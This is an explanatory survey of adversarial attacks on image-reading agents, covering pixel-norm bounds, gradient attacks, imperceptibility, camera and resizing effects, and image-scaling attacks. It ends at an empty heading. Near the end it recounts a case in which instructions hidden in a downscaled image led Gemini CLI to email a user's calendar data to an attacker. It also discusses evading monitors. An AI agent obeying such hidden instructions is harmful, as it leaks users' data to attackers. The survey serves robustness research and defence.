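# Imperceptibility and pixel-norm bounds in adversarial attacks on agents that see

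## Visual agents, adversarial perturbations and pixel norms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning system's input, chosen to make the system go wrong. Researchers first studied these changes in image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, but visual agents have the same weakness. A visual agent repeatedly receives images and chooses actions from them. Examples include a program that plays a video game from the screen, a robot that steers by camera, and a web agent that reads screenshots and clicks. Unlike a classifier's error, which mislabels one picture, an agent's error leads to an action that changes which images the agent receives next.

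Papers on adversarial attacks often describe these changes as imperceptible. Most of them mean that no pixel value changes by more than a small bound, written ε (epsilon). An ordinary 8-bit image stores each brightness value as a grey level from 0 to 255, so papers usually give ε as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning eight grey levels. The bound is popular partly because it is easy to compute with, but it doesn't show whether anybody would notice the change.

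### The agent loop

At each time step the agent receives an observation (an image or a short stack of images), chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

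The agent's policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Theorists mostly work with a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value V(s) is the discounted return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted return it can expect if it starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows its policy.

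Atari games are the usual test bed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first attacks on trained game players. The policies it attacked took the last four frames of the game as input, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame was converted to grayscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the input has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. A deep Q-network (DQN), a common type of agent, estimates Q for every joystick action and takes the one with the highest estimate. In the formulas for such an agent, "the state s" is this stack of images, although the full state of the game may include things that the screen does not show.

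### An attacker between the world and the agent

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal setting for attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an attacker ν to the ordinary Markov decision process and, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may put in its place. At each time step, the attacker picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent chooses its action after seeing only ν(s). The next state then depends on that action and the true state s.

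An attacker who changes the agent's observations but not its environment can do harm only through the actions the agent chooses. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm, where noise added to the camera image does not move the object on the table. This setting differs from three related ones. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state but the physics varies, for instance through a change in mass or friction. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the real state. In a partially observable process, observations are imperfect but follow fixed probabilities, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, cannot represent an attacker who looks for the worst case.

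For a fixed policy, the worst-case value Ṽ under attack satisfies this equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The false observation ŝ enters only the policy, while the transition and the reward use the true state s. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to Ṽ, and they give a three-state example of how far Ṽ can fall below the ordinary value. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who shows the second state in place of the first, and the first in place of the other two, makes that policy choose wrongly in every state and earn zero total reward. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward. They also show that a best policy may not exist once an attacker is present, because raising the value of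 one state may lower the value of another. They bound the lost value by how much an allowed observation can shift the action probabilities.

Everything then turns on B(s). An attacker with no limit could replace the screen with anything at all, and the problem would become trivial. Zhang and colleagues describe B(s) as usually a set of "neighboring" states, close enough that the observation stays meaningful though inaccurate. Their theory works for any such set. Luu and colleagues make the choice that most work on images makes, and take every observation within ε of the true one in L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value:

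B(s, ε) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε}

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that changes to observations are norm-bounded because so many earlier studies had done so. This bound is a modelling choice. It is a further assumption that every image within the bound still means what the original did, and nothing in the decision process guarantees this.

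A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Its assumptions often favour the attacker. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows an attacker who knows the policy and every defence, has a clean copy of the environment to practise in, and sees the true state in real time. The attacker's goal is to minimise the agent's long-term reward. Even with these advantages, finding the optimal adversary is NP-hard, according to *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which means that no efficient general method is known. One response, used in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to treat the attack as its own decision process, in which the actions are perturbations and the attacker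 learns over long horizons. A simpler and older response is to attack each observation separately using gradients, a method that depends on how one measures the size of a change.

### Four measures of the same change

Take a screen of four pixels and write the perturbation δ as the list of changes to them, in grey levels. Four measures are in common use:

- L0 counts the values that changed at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.)
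- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (4, 4, −4, −4) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 16, 0, 0) | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

An L-infinity bound of 4 allows the first two changes and excludes the third. An L1 bound of 16 allows all three, so it does not distinguish a faint change spread over the whole screen from one conspicuous dot. The L-infinity bound does not distinguish the first two changes, although the second alters twice as many pixels and has more than twice the total change.

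The L-infinity norm misses more of the total change as the image gets larger. If all d values of an input move by ε, the L-infinity norm is ε whatever d is, but the L2 norm is ε√d and the L1 norm is εd. For the Atari input, d is 28,224 and √d is 168, so a change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of 168 × 8/255, about 5.3. A colour screenshot of 1280 × 720 pixels has 2,764,800 values, three per pixel, and the same bound permits an L2 norm of about 52. The L1 norms are about 885 and 86,700. Within the same L2 norms, an attacker could instead flip at most 27 values from black to white on the Atari input, roughly a 5 × 5 block in one frame, and 2,721 on the screenshot, enough for a square of 30 × 30 pixels. A comparison between a game player and a web agent therefore has to give the input size as well as ε, because ε = 8/255 permits very different amounts of total change in the two cases.

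The same conversion can be used to compare attacks under different norms. Huang and colleagues match their budgets by allowing an L2 norm of up to ε√d and an L1 norm of up to εd, the sizes of a perturbation that moves every value by ε. The L-infinity ball lies inside the matched L2 ball, which lies inside the matched L1 ball, so the L1 attacker has the most freedom at the same ε. As one would expect, the L1 attacks in their study did the most damage.

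### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose an agent sees the four-pixel screen and can go left or right. Its score for left minus its score for right is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x, with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2). The screen shows x = (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.55) on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum is 0.2, so the agent goes left.

An attacker who wants the agent to go right must push the sum below zero. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, and the L-infinity bound limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose the four changes independently. The first pixel has weight 2, so darkening it by the full ε lowers the sum by 2ε. The second has weight −1, so brightening it by ε lowers the sum by ε. The third should be darkened and the fourth brightened, also by ε. Changing any pixel by less than ε would lower the sum by less. The total fall is (2 + 1 + 3 + 2)ε = 8ε, which is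 0.25 at ε = 8/255. The sum drops to −0.05 and the agent goes right. If the attacker had brightened all four pixels by 8/255, the sum would have risen by 0.06 and the agent would have gone left by a larger margin, even though that perturbation has the same L-infinity norm.

The same reasoning applies in general. Among all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the product w · δ is largest at δ = ε · sign(w), where sign replaces each weight by +1 or −1, and the maximum is ε‖w‖₁. Reversing the signs lowers the sum instead. The agent in the example changes its decision once 8ε exceeds 0.2, which happens when ε passes 6.4 grey levels. Nie and colleagues define this threshold for any policy as the robust radius, the radius of the largest L-infinity ball around an observation inside which the decision stays the same.

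Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this sum to explain adversarial examples. If an input has n values and the weights have average size m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. The small changes add up because they push the sum in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels. If the weights are equal in size, random signs typically shift the sum by only εm√n, so on an Atari input the chosen perturbation shifts it 168 times as far. An experiment in the same paper is consistent with this explanation. A network for reading handwritten digits misread 89.4% of adversarial images after ordinary training and 86.2% after training with random ±ε noise, but 17.9% after training on adversarial images.

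Neural networks are not weighted sums, but over a short distance a straight-line approximation may serve. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x when the right output is y. Its gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises, and so takes the place of w. The closed solution becomes the fast gradient sign method:

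δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. Their logistic regression model for distinguishing 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the method raised to 99% with ε = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. For deep networks the method is an approximation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that works.

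Every pixel value changes by exactly ε, with two exceptions. The first is a value with zero gradient, which does not change. The second comes from clipping. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attackers clip the result to the range from 0 to 255 to keep it a valid image. A black pixel that the formula would darken therefore stays black.

Nobody has labelled the right action for each frame an agent sees, so Huang and colleagues assume that the trained policy plays well and use its preferred action as y. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on that action, so raising the loss makes the action less likely. A DQN has no action probabilities. It takes the action with the highest Q estimate, and a small change to the image usually doesn't alter that choice, so the gradient is zero almost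 everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turn the Q estimates into probabilities with a softmax, but only to compute the attack. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) shows that when the softmax is sharp, this loss is roughly proportional to the gap between the highest Q estimate on the altered image and the estimate on that image for the action the agent originally preferred. An attacker who wants one particular action can instead use that action as y and reverse the sign of the step, so that the loss falls.

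### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where one computes it, and a single step of size ε may overshoot. The remedy is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, as:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

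Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. For an L-infinity ball, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and a pixel starts at grey level 100. If the gradient keeps its sign, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the sign flips at the fifth step, the pixel drops back to 106. PGD can therefore leave pixels strictly inside the bound, unlike the fast gradient sign method, which is PGD with a single step from the original image and α = ε.

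Because a network's loss surface has many peaks, attackers often run PGD from several random starting points inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. They also used PGD for defence, by training networks to minimise the loss that the attack maximises.

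This evidence concerns classifiers. PGD, as usually applied to an agent, maximises a loss at a single time step, whereas the attacker in the state-adversarial process minimises the return over a whole episode. The perturbation that most disturbs the current choice may not be the one that most reduces later reward. An agent that keeps its score under PGD at some ε has withstood one method of searching B(s), and its worst-case value may still be lower than its test score.

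## What "imperceptible" can mean and to whom

Whether someone perceives a change depends on who is looking, what they can compare the image with, and what they are trying to judge. Researchers use "imperceptible" for at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

- An attacked image is indistinguishable from the original if an observer cannot tell the two apart side by side. To test this, show people the original and two further images, one an exact copy and one attacked, and ask which of the two differs. They should be right about half the time.
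- An attacked image is unsuspicious if an inspector who lacks the original notices nothing odd. To test this, mix attacked images with ordinary ones, show them one at a time and ask the inspector to flag any that look wrong. The inspector should flag the attacked images no more often than the others.
- A change is meaning-preserving if the image still shows the same task-relevant facts. To test this, show the original to some competent people and the attacked image to others, and ask what they would do. Their answers should match.
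- An attack is statistically undetectable if no test separates attacked observations from normal ones. Both kinds must then have the same probability distribution. One can prove this for a simple model, but an experiment can only show that the tests tried so far have failed.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out five sets of rules for attackers. Three correspond to indistinguishable, unsuspicious and meaning-preserving changes. The other two let the attacker build an input from scratch, either with some required content (a spam email must carry its advertisement) or with no restriction. They point out that even the result of comparing the original and changed inputs side by side depends on how long people look and how much they want to find a difference.

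An image can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a video game draws its sky in one colour, and an attacker raises scattered sky pixels by one grey level. A player who compares the two screens will probably see no difference, but a program that counts colours will find an extra one. If an attacker changes a price on a shopping page from $19 to $79, the page looks normal to anyone who never saw the original, although its meaning has changed. Gilmer and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which pirates crop a pay-per-view boxing match, or film it off a television, to get it past automatic copyright checks. Viewers can see the alteration but don't mind, because they can still follow the fight.

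An attack can be statistically undetectable and still change the meaning of what the agent sees. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. If an attacker always shows the wrong state, every decision is spoiled, but the agent sees A two times in three instead of one, which reveals the attack over many episodes. The attacker can avoid this by showing the wrong state every time the truth is A and half the time when it is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as it would without an attack. What it sees is still false two times in three, and its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6.

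### Who is the inspector?

The usual reason for keeping a perturbation small is to avoid detection. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, describe an inspector who checks for suspicious items before they reach the classifier. They acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original image and would then have to judge whether the attacked image looks suspicious by itself.

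Work on agents makes the same assumption. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) require a small norm, and exclude cruder attacks such as swapping one video frame for another, so that the attacker can evade anomaly detectors or human observers. Their attacks reduced the returns of agents playing three Atari games by up to 100%, with an L-infinity bound as low as 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. It is less clear who the human observer would be. A person watching such a game live would see up to 60 frames a second, with no clean copy of any frame to compare it with.

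A web agent that processes a shop's orders by reading screenshots and clicking might have a live supervisor during the day, but it has none overnight. Even during the day, the supervisor's monitor may not show the image that reaches the agent. If the attacker alters the screenshot after the computer captures it, the supervisor sees an ordinary page, however large the change, and can notice only that the agent clicks in odd places.

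Somebody may read the logs in the morning. If the logs include screenshots and not just a list of actions, this person can take as long as they like and enlarge any part of an image. But by then the orders have already gone out. An image that doesn't look suspicious would help the attacker avoid blame or repeat the attack the next night, although the first night's attack would have worked without it.

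If an automatic monitor checks the observations, the attacker only has to pass that monitor's test, which is easier than being statistically undetectable. What the monitor detects may also have little to do with what a person would notice. For example, a monitor that counts colours would catch a one-level change to the colour of the sky but miss a forged price drawn in the page's usual colours.

An attacker doesn't need stealth if nobody is checking the input. Borji (2022) argues in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that this happens often enough to make the assumption of imperceptibility pointless. People cannot always check the input of a system that runs at scale, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. This seems right for the overnight agent, since an attacker who knows the shop's hours can choose when to attack.

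Even when no person is watching the screen, it matters whether a change preserves meaning, because that determines whether the agent made a mistake. Suppose the attacker replaces the delivery address on the screen and the agent ships to the address shown. The agent has read the page correctly, and the shop's problem is that someone could tamper with the page. Now suppose the attacker covers the page in garish noise but leaves the true address legible, and the agent ships somewhere else. A person would easily notice the noise, but the agent has still made an error that a competent clerk would have avoided.

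### The argument behind the bound

When researchers treat a successful small-norm attack as proof of a faulty policy, they rely on an argument that one can write out as follows:

1. A change with a small norm goes unnoticed.
2. An unnoticed change preserves meaning.
3. Observations with the same meaning call for the same action.
4. Therefore, if a small-norm change makes the agent act differently, the policy has made an error.

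Premise 1 is false for a given bound if people reliably notice even one change within it under the viewing conditions that matter. Researchers have seldom tested this. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. In their own experiment with 42 people, Sen and colleagues found that no pixel norm fits what people notice. Whether premise 1 holds also depends on the size of ε. Gilmer and colleagues accept that people cannot see a sufficiently small change, but they observed in 2018 that the newer papers mostly allowed visible ones. They also give the example of an image shifted sideways by one pixel, which is hard to see but large in every norm. This example shows that the bound excludes some changes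 that an attacker could easily hide, but it does not refute premise 1, which is only about changes within the bound.

Premise 2 is plausible or false depending on what "unnoticed" means. If it means only that the image looks unsuspicious, the forged price is a counterexample. If it means that people cannot tell the two images apart, the premise is close to true by definition, and Gilmer and colleagues treat it that way. An exception would be a task that depends on facts people cannot see, such as reading temperatures from a thermal image, where a robot might need to respond to a difference of one grey level. Borji notes that the right answer may come from an expert or a physical measurement rather than the average person. Evidence of such an exception would be a pair of images that observers cannot tell apart but that an independent measurement shows to differ in a fact relevant to the task.

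The argument can also work without an inspector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes the usual assumption that a small change, under the chosen measure, leaves the input's true class unchanged. This assumption replaces premises 1 and 2 because it links a small norm directly to the same meaning. It suits the overnight agent better because it doesn't depend on anyone being awake. A single image within the bound that shows something different from the original would refute it.

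For a classifier, premise 3 is almost trivial, because the same object gets the same label. An agent, however, often has several good actions. If two routes through a maze are equally short, a perturbation that sends the agent right instead of left changes its action without reducing its return. To tell whether a changed action was an error, one has to compare the returns that follow the two actions from the same state. If they are equal, the change shows only that the policy is sensitive to the perturbation. Tekgul and colleagues account for this by computing their perturbations only from "critical" states, in which the agent estimates that some actions are clearly better than others.

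The argument also assumes that the original action was right, though papers often don't say so. Carlini and colleagues mention that many studies of classifiers count an attack only if the system classified the clean image correctly. Agents have no correct labels to check their actions against, and where the trained policy plays badly, a perturbation could replace a bad action with a better one.

### Whether attackers need invisibility

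Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling example. Stealth may give an attacker deniability or more time before discovery, but an attacker who can't achieve it will usually settle for a more visible attack.

The example Gilmer and colleagues discuss at greatest length is a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars crash. Knocking the sign over would be much easier, since it takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Stop signs also fall over without any attacker, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The paper also describes an attacker who changes nothing and waits for an ordinary input that the system gets wrong. Many defences against small perturbations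 make this attacker's job easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 in L-infinity norm. At the time, nobody had broken it within that bound. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, by any amount, the digit stayed legible but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In another attack they drew a line at random across the image, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error. Both results are consistent with what the classifier's designers claimed because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence. But someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to stay inside the threat model.

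Later work on security supports the view that real attackers keep things simple. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which draws on a survey of 271 practitioners, concludes that research often assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice, although every threat model it examined applies in some real settings.

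This evidence mostly concerns gradients and access, but an attacker can make small changes without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random modifications and keeps the best. Records of past attacks are also biased, because an attack that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in them. They are weak evidence that invisible attacks are rare, though they do show that visible ones often succeed.

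Carlini and colleagues concede much of this. (Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the fast gradient sign method, is an author of both papers.) They call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited and agree that it matches real threats imperfectly, but they defend it as a precise test. Because the bound defines exactly what the attacker may do, other researchers can try to disprove a claim of robustness. They add that a system that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although one that passes may also fail against them.

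They also see uses for the test when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

An agent that fails a test with a small norm bound will also fail against a real attacker who can change pixels in all the ways the norm-bounded attacker can. Someone who controls the overnight agent's screenshots is such an attacker. A pedestrian in front of a robot's camera cannot choose the value of each pixel, so a robot that fails at ε = 1/255 might still be safe from pedestrians.

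According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded attacks in their 2014 paper as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best solutions so far had come from training directly against the bound and did not seem to carry over. On this evidence, passing a norm-bounded test is weak grounds for trusting an agent with a forged page, though failing one at small ε is a useful warning when the attacker can edit the image.

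### Attacks that alter no pixels

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who, like a pedestrian, can affect what the victim observes only by acting in the same world. Gleave and colleagues used agents that earlier researchers had trained by having them play two-player simulated robot games against each other for at least 680 million time steps. They kept one agent's policy fixed as the victim and trained a new opponent for 20 million steps to beat it. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

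In one game a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of episodes against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. So the runner had been falling because of what it observed. Strange behavior alone does not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. The method was less reliable in a sumo game, where the attacker loses if it falls over. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring and beat one victim in 88% of episodes, but it did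 worse than normal opponents against two others.

The victim's observations are accurate here, so there is no perturbation for a pixel norm to measure. A spectator would notice the odd behaviour at once. A monitor might detect it too, since the activity inside the victim's network differed measurably from that against normal opponents. Yet a competent runner would go round the body on the ground, so the fall is the policy's error, and that conclusion does not depend on premise 1 or 2. These victims received joint positions and other body measurements instead of images, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on agents that see through a camera.

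Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to around 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that won at least as often as the first had. It also lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner.

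## Where in the image pipeline the bound is measured

A pixel norm measures the difference between the image an agent receives under attack and the one it would have received otherwise. But an image changes form several times before it reaches the agent, and this difference varies from stage to stage. An Atari game draws a colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels, and other software turns it into one of the four 84 × 84 grayscale frames that the agent receives. A robot's image passes through a lens and a sensor, and the robot may compress it before sending it. A change of eight grey levels at one stage may have no effect at the next, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it applies to.

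The stage also determines what access the attacker needs. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) describes a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the agent runs. Someone who paints the road changes the scene before the camera records it. Someone who intercepts the feed can edit image files, and someone who controls the server can edit the numbers that enter the neural network.

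### Through the camera

An attacker who alters the physical scene cannot set pixel values directly. Lighting, distance, angle and sensor noise affect them, and the camera then rounds the result to whole grey levels. A reader can infer little about the photograph from a bound on a printed picture, because even a photo of the unaltered print differs from the original file by far more than a few grey levels.

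Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how often bounded perturbations survive this step. They altered photographs to fool an image classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and cropped each picture back to its original size. They compared the fast gradient sign method with an iterative method that pushes the classifier towards the label it scored as least likely. The table shows how often the classifier still labelled the attacked images correctly. The last column gives the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working after the images were printed and photographed.

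| Method | ε in grey levels | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Least-likely label | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely label | 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% |
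| Least-likely label | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| Least-likely label | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

The iterative attack was much stronger on the files than on the photos. At ε = 4, the classifier's accuracy was 75.8% on photos of attacked images and 76.8% on photos of clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. Selecting the images that fooled the classifier most confidently didn't help the attack survive. For the least-likely method at ε = 16, the destruction rate among those images was even higher, at 87.5%.

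"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested image changes one at a time, on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped under 5% of the fast attacks and under 20% of the least-likely ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but none of them stopped every attack. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which includes perturbations that vary from pixel to pixel, so an attacker who edits the image before compression risks losing part of the perturbation. Editing after decompression avoids this loss. JPEG can also change a pixel by more than ε by itself, so an image that is within the bound before compression may exceed it afterward.

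Two papers from 2017 reached opposite conclusions about whether such attacks matter outside a computer, but their results are compatible. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* reported that changing the distance between camera and picture severely disrupts most attacks. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* computed attacks that account for such changes by optimising over many viewpoints, lighting conditions and amounts of camera noise. Its best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle meant to be classified as a rifle. Across 200 attacked 3D examples, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 83.4% of the time on average. A camera destroys perturbations that depend on one exact grid of pixels, but an attacker who plans for the camera can find perturbations that survive it. This matters for a robot, which sees the same object from many distances as it moves.

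### Colour conversion and resizing

Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel by a weighted sum. A common formula for luminance, or perceived brightness, is

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

The luminance weights add up to 1, so if no colour value changes by more than ε, the luminance can't either. A bound on the colour screen therefore also holds for the grayscale frame, but the reverse is not true. To raise the luminance by ε, an attacker who controls the colour screen must raise all three colour values by ε or raise at least one of them by more than ε. Using blue alone would take an increase of about 8.8ε.

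Some colour changes have no effect on the agent. If an attacker raises blue by 50 grey levels and lowers red by 19, the luminance rises by 0.02 of a level, which rounding removes. A person watching the game in colour might well notice the change, but the agent would receive the same frame.

Resizing has a similar effect if it averages neighbouring pixels. When a 210 × 160 frame is reduced to 84 × 84, each new pixel covers about 4.8 old ones. Averaging cannot increase the largest change, so a bound of ε on the full frame still holds on the small one. But a new pixel changes by the full ε only if all the old pixels it covers change by ε in the same direction. If half increase and half decrease, the changes cancel. An attack computed on the small frame can therefore be hard to reproduce on the screen, even though the bound permits it.

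Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps one original pixel for each new one and ignores the rest. In the Atari case it would keep 7,056 of 33,600 pixels, and an attacker could change the other 79% without affecting the agent. Bicubic scaling computes each new pixel from 16 original ones and gives some of them negative weights. In a common version, a new pixel that falls halfway between original ones has weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 along each axis. The absolute values of these weights add up to 1.25 along one axis and about 1.56 over both. An attacker who matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight can therefore turn a change of 8 grey levels in the full image into one of 12.5 in the small image, so the bound no longer holds after resizing.

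### Pictures that change when they shrink

Attackers can exploit this uneven treatment of pixels to make the small image show something completely different. Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel in 16. An attacker takes a harmless picture and overwrites only the pixels that the program will keep, using pixels from another picture. At full size, a person sees the harmless picture with scattered dots, but the model receives only the other picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of a sloth that turns into a shark when TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, shrinks the image to 299 × 299 pixels with its default settings.

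*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size of the small image, not the model. The model classifies the shark correctly, so the problem is the tampering and not the model's judgement, as with the replaced delivery address.

Image-scaling attacks exceed a small L-infinity bound both before and after downscaling. Overwritten pixels in the full-size image can change by up to 255 grey levels, and the downscaled image is a different picture. The attack is hidden because few pixels change and the person looks at the full-size image, not the small one the model receives. Researchers differ on how well hidden it has to be. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) requires only that the large picture make sense to a person and differ in meaning from the small one, while *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural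 Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) requires the large picture to be indistinguishable from the original. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) extends the attack to the processing of a camera's raw data.

Recent products have been vulnerable too. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that contain readable instructions only after they are shrunk. The attackers start with a picture that has large dark areas. They brighten the pixels to which bicubic scaling gives the most weight, so that the background turns red in the small image and black text stands out against it. In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which was set up to use other applications without asking for confirmation. The hidden text made it email the user's calendar data to the attacker.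 Gemini CLI showed no preview of the small image, and Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, displayed only the full-size one.

Trail of Bits had to identify the scaling algorithm each product used, which it did with test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles. It advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or to show users exactly what the model receives. Another defence is area scaling, which averages all the pixels that a new pixel covers. In the example above, a dot that changes by 160 grey levels would shift the new pixel by only 10. A program can also detect an attack by scaling the small image back up and checking whether it differs greatly from the original.

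### At the network's input

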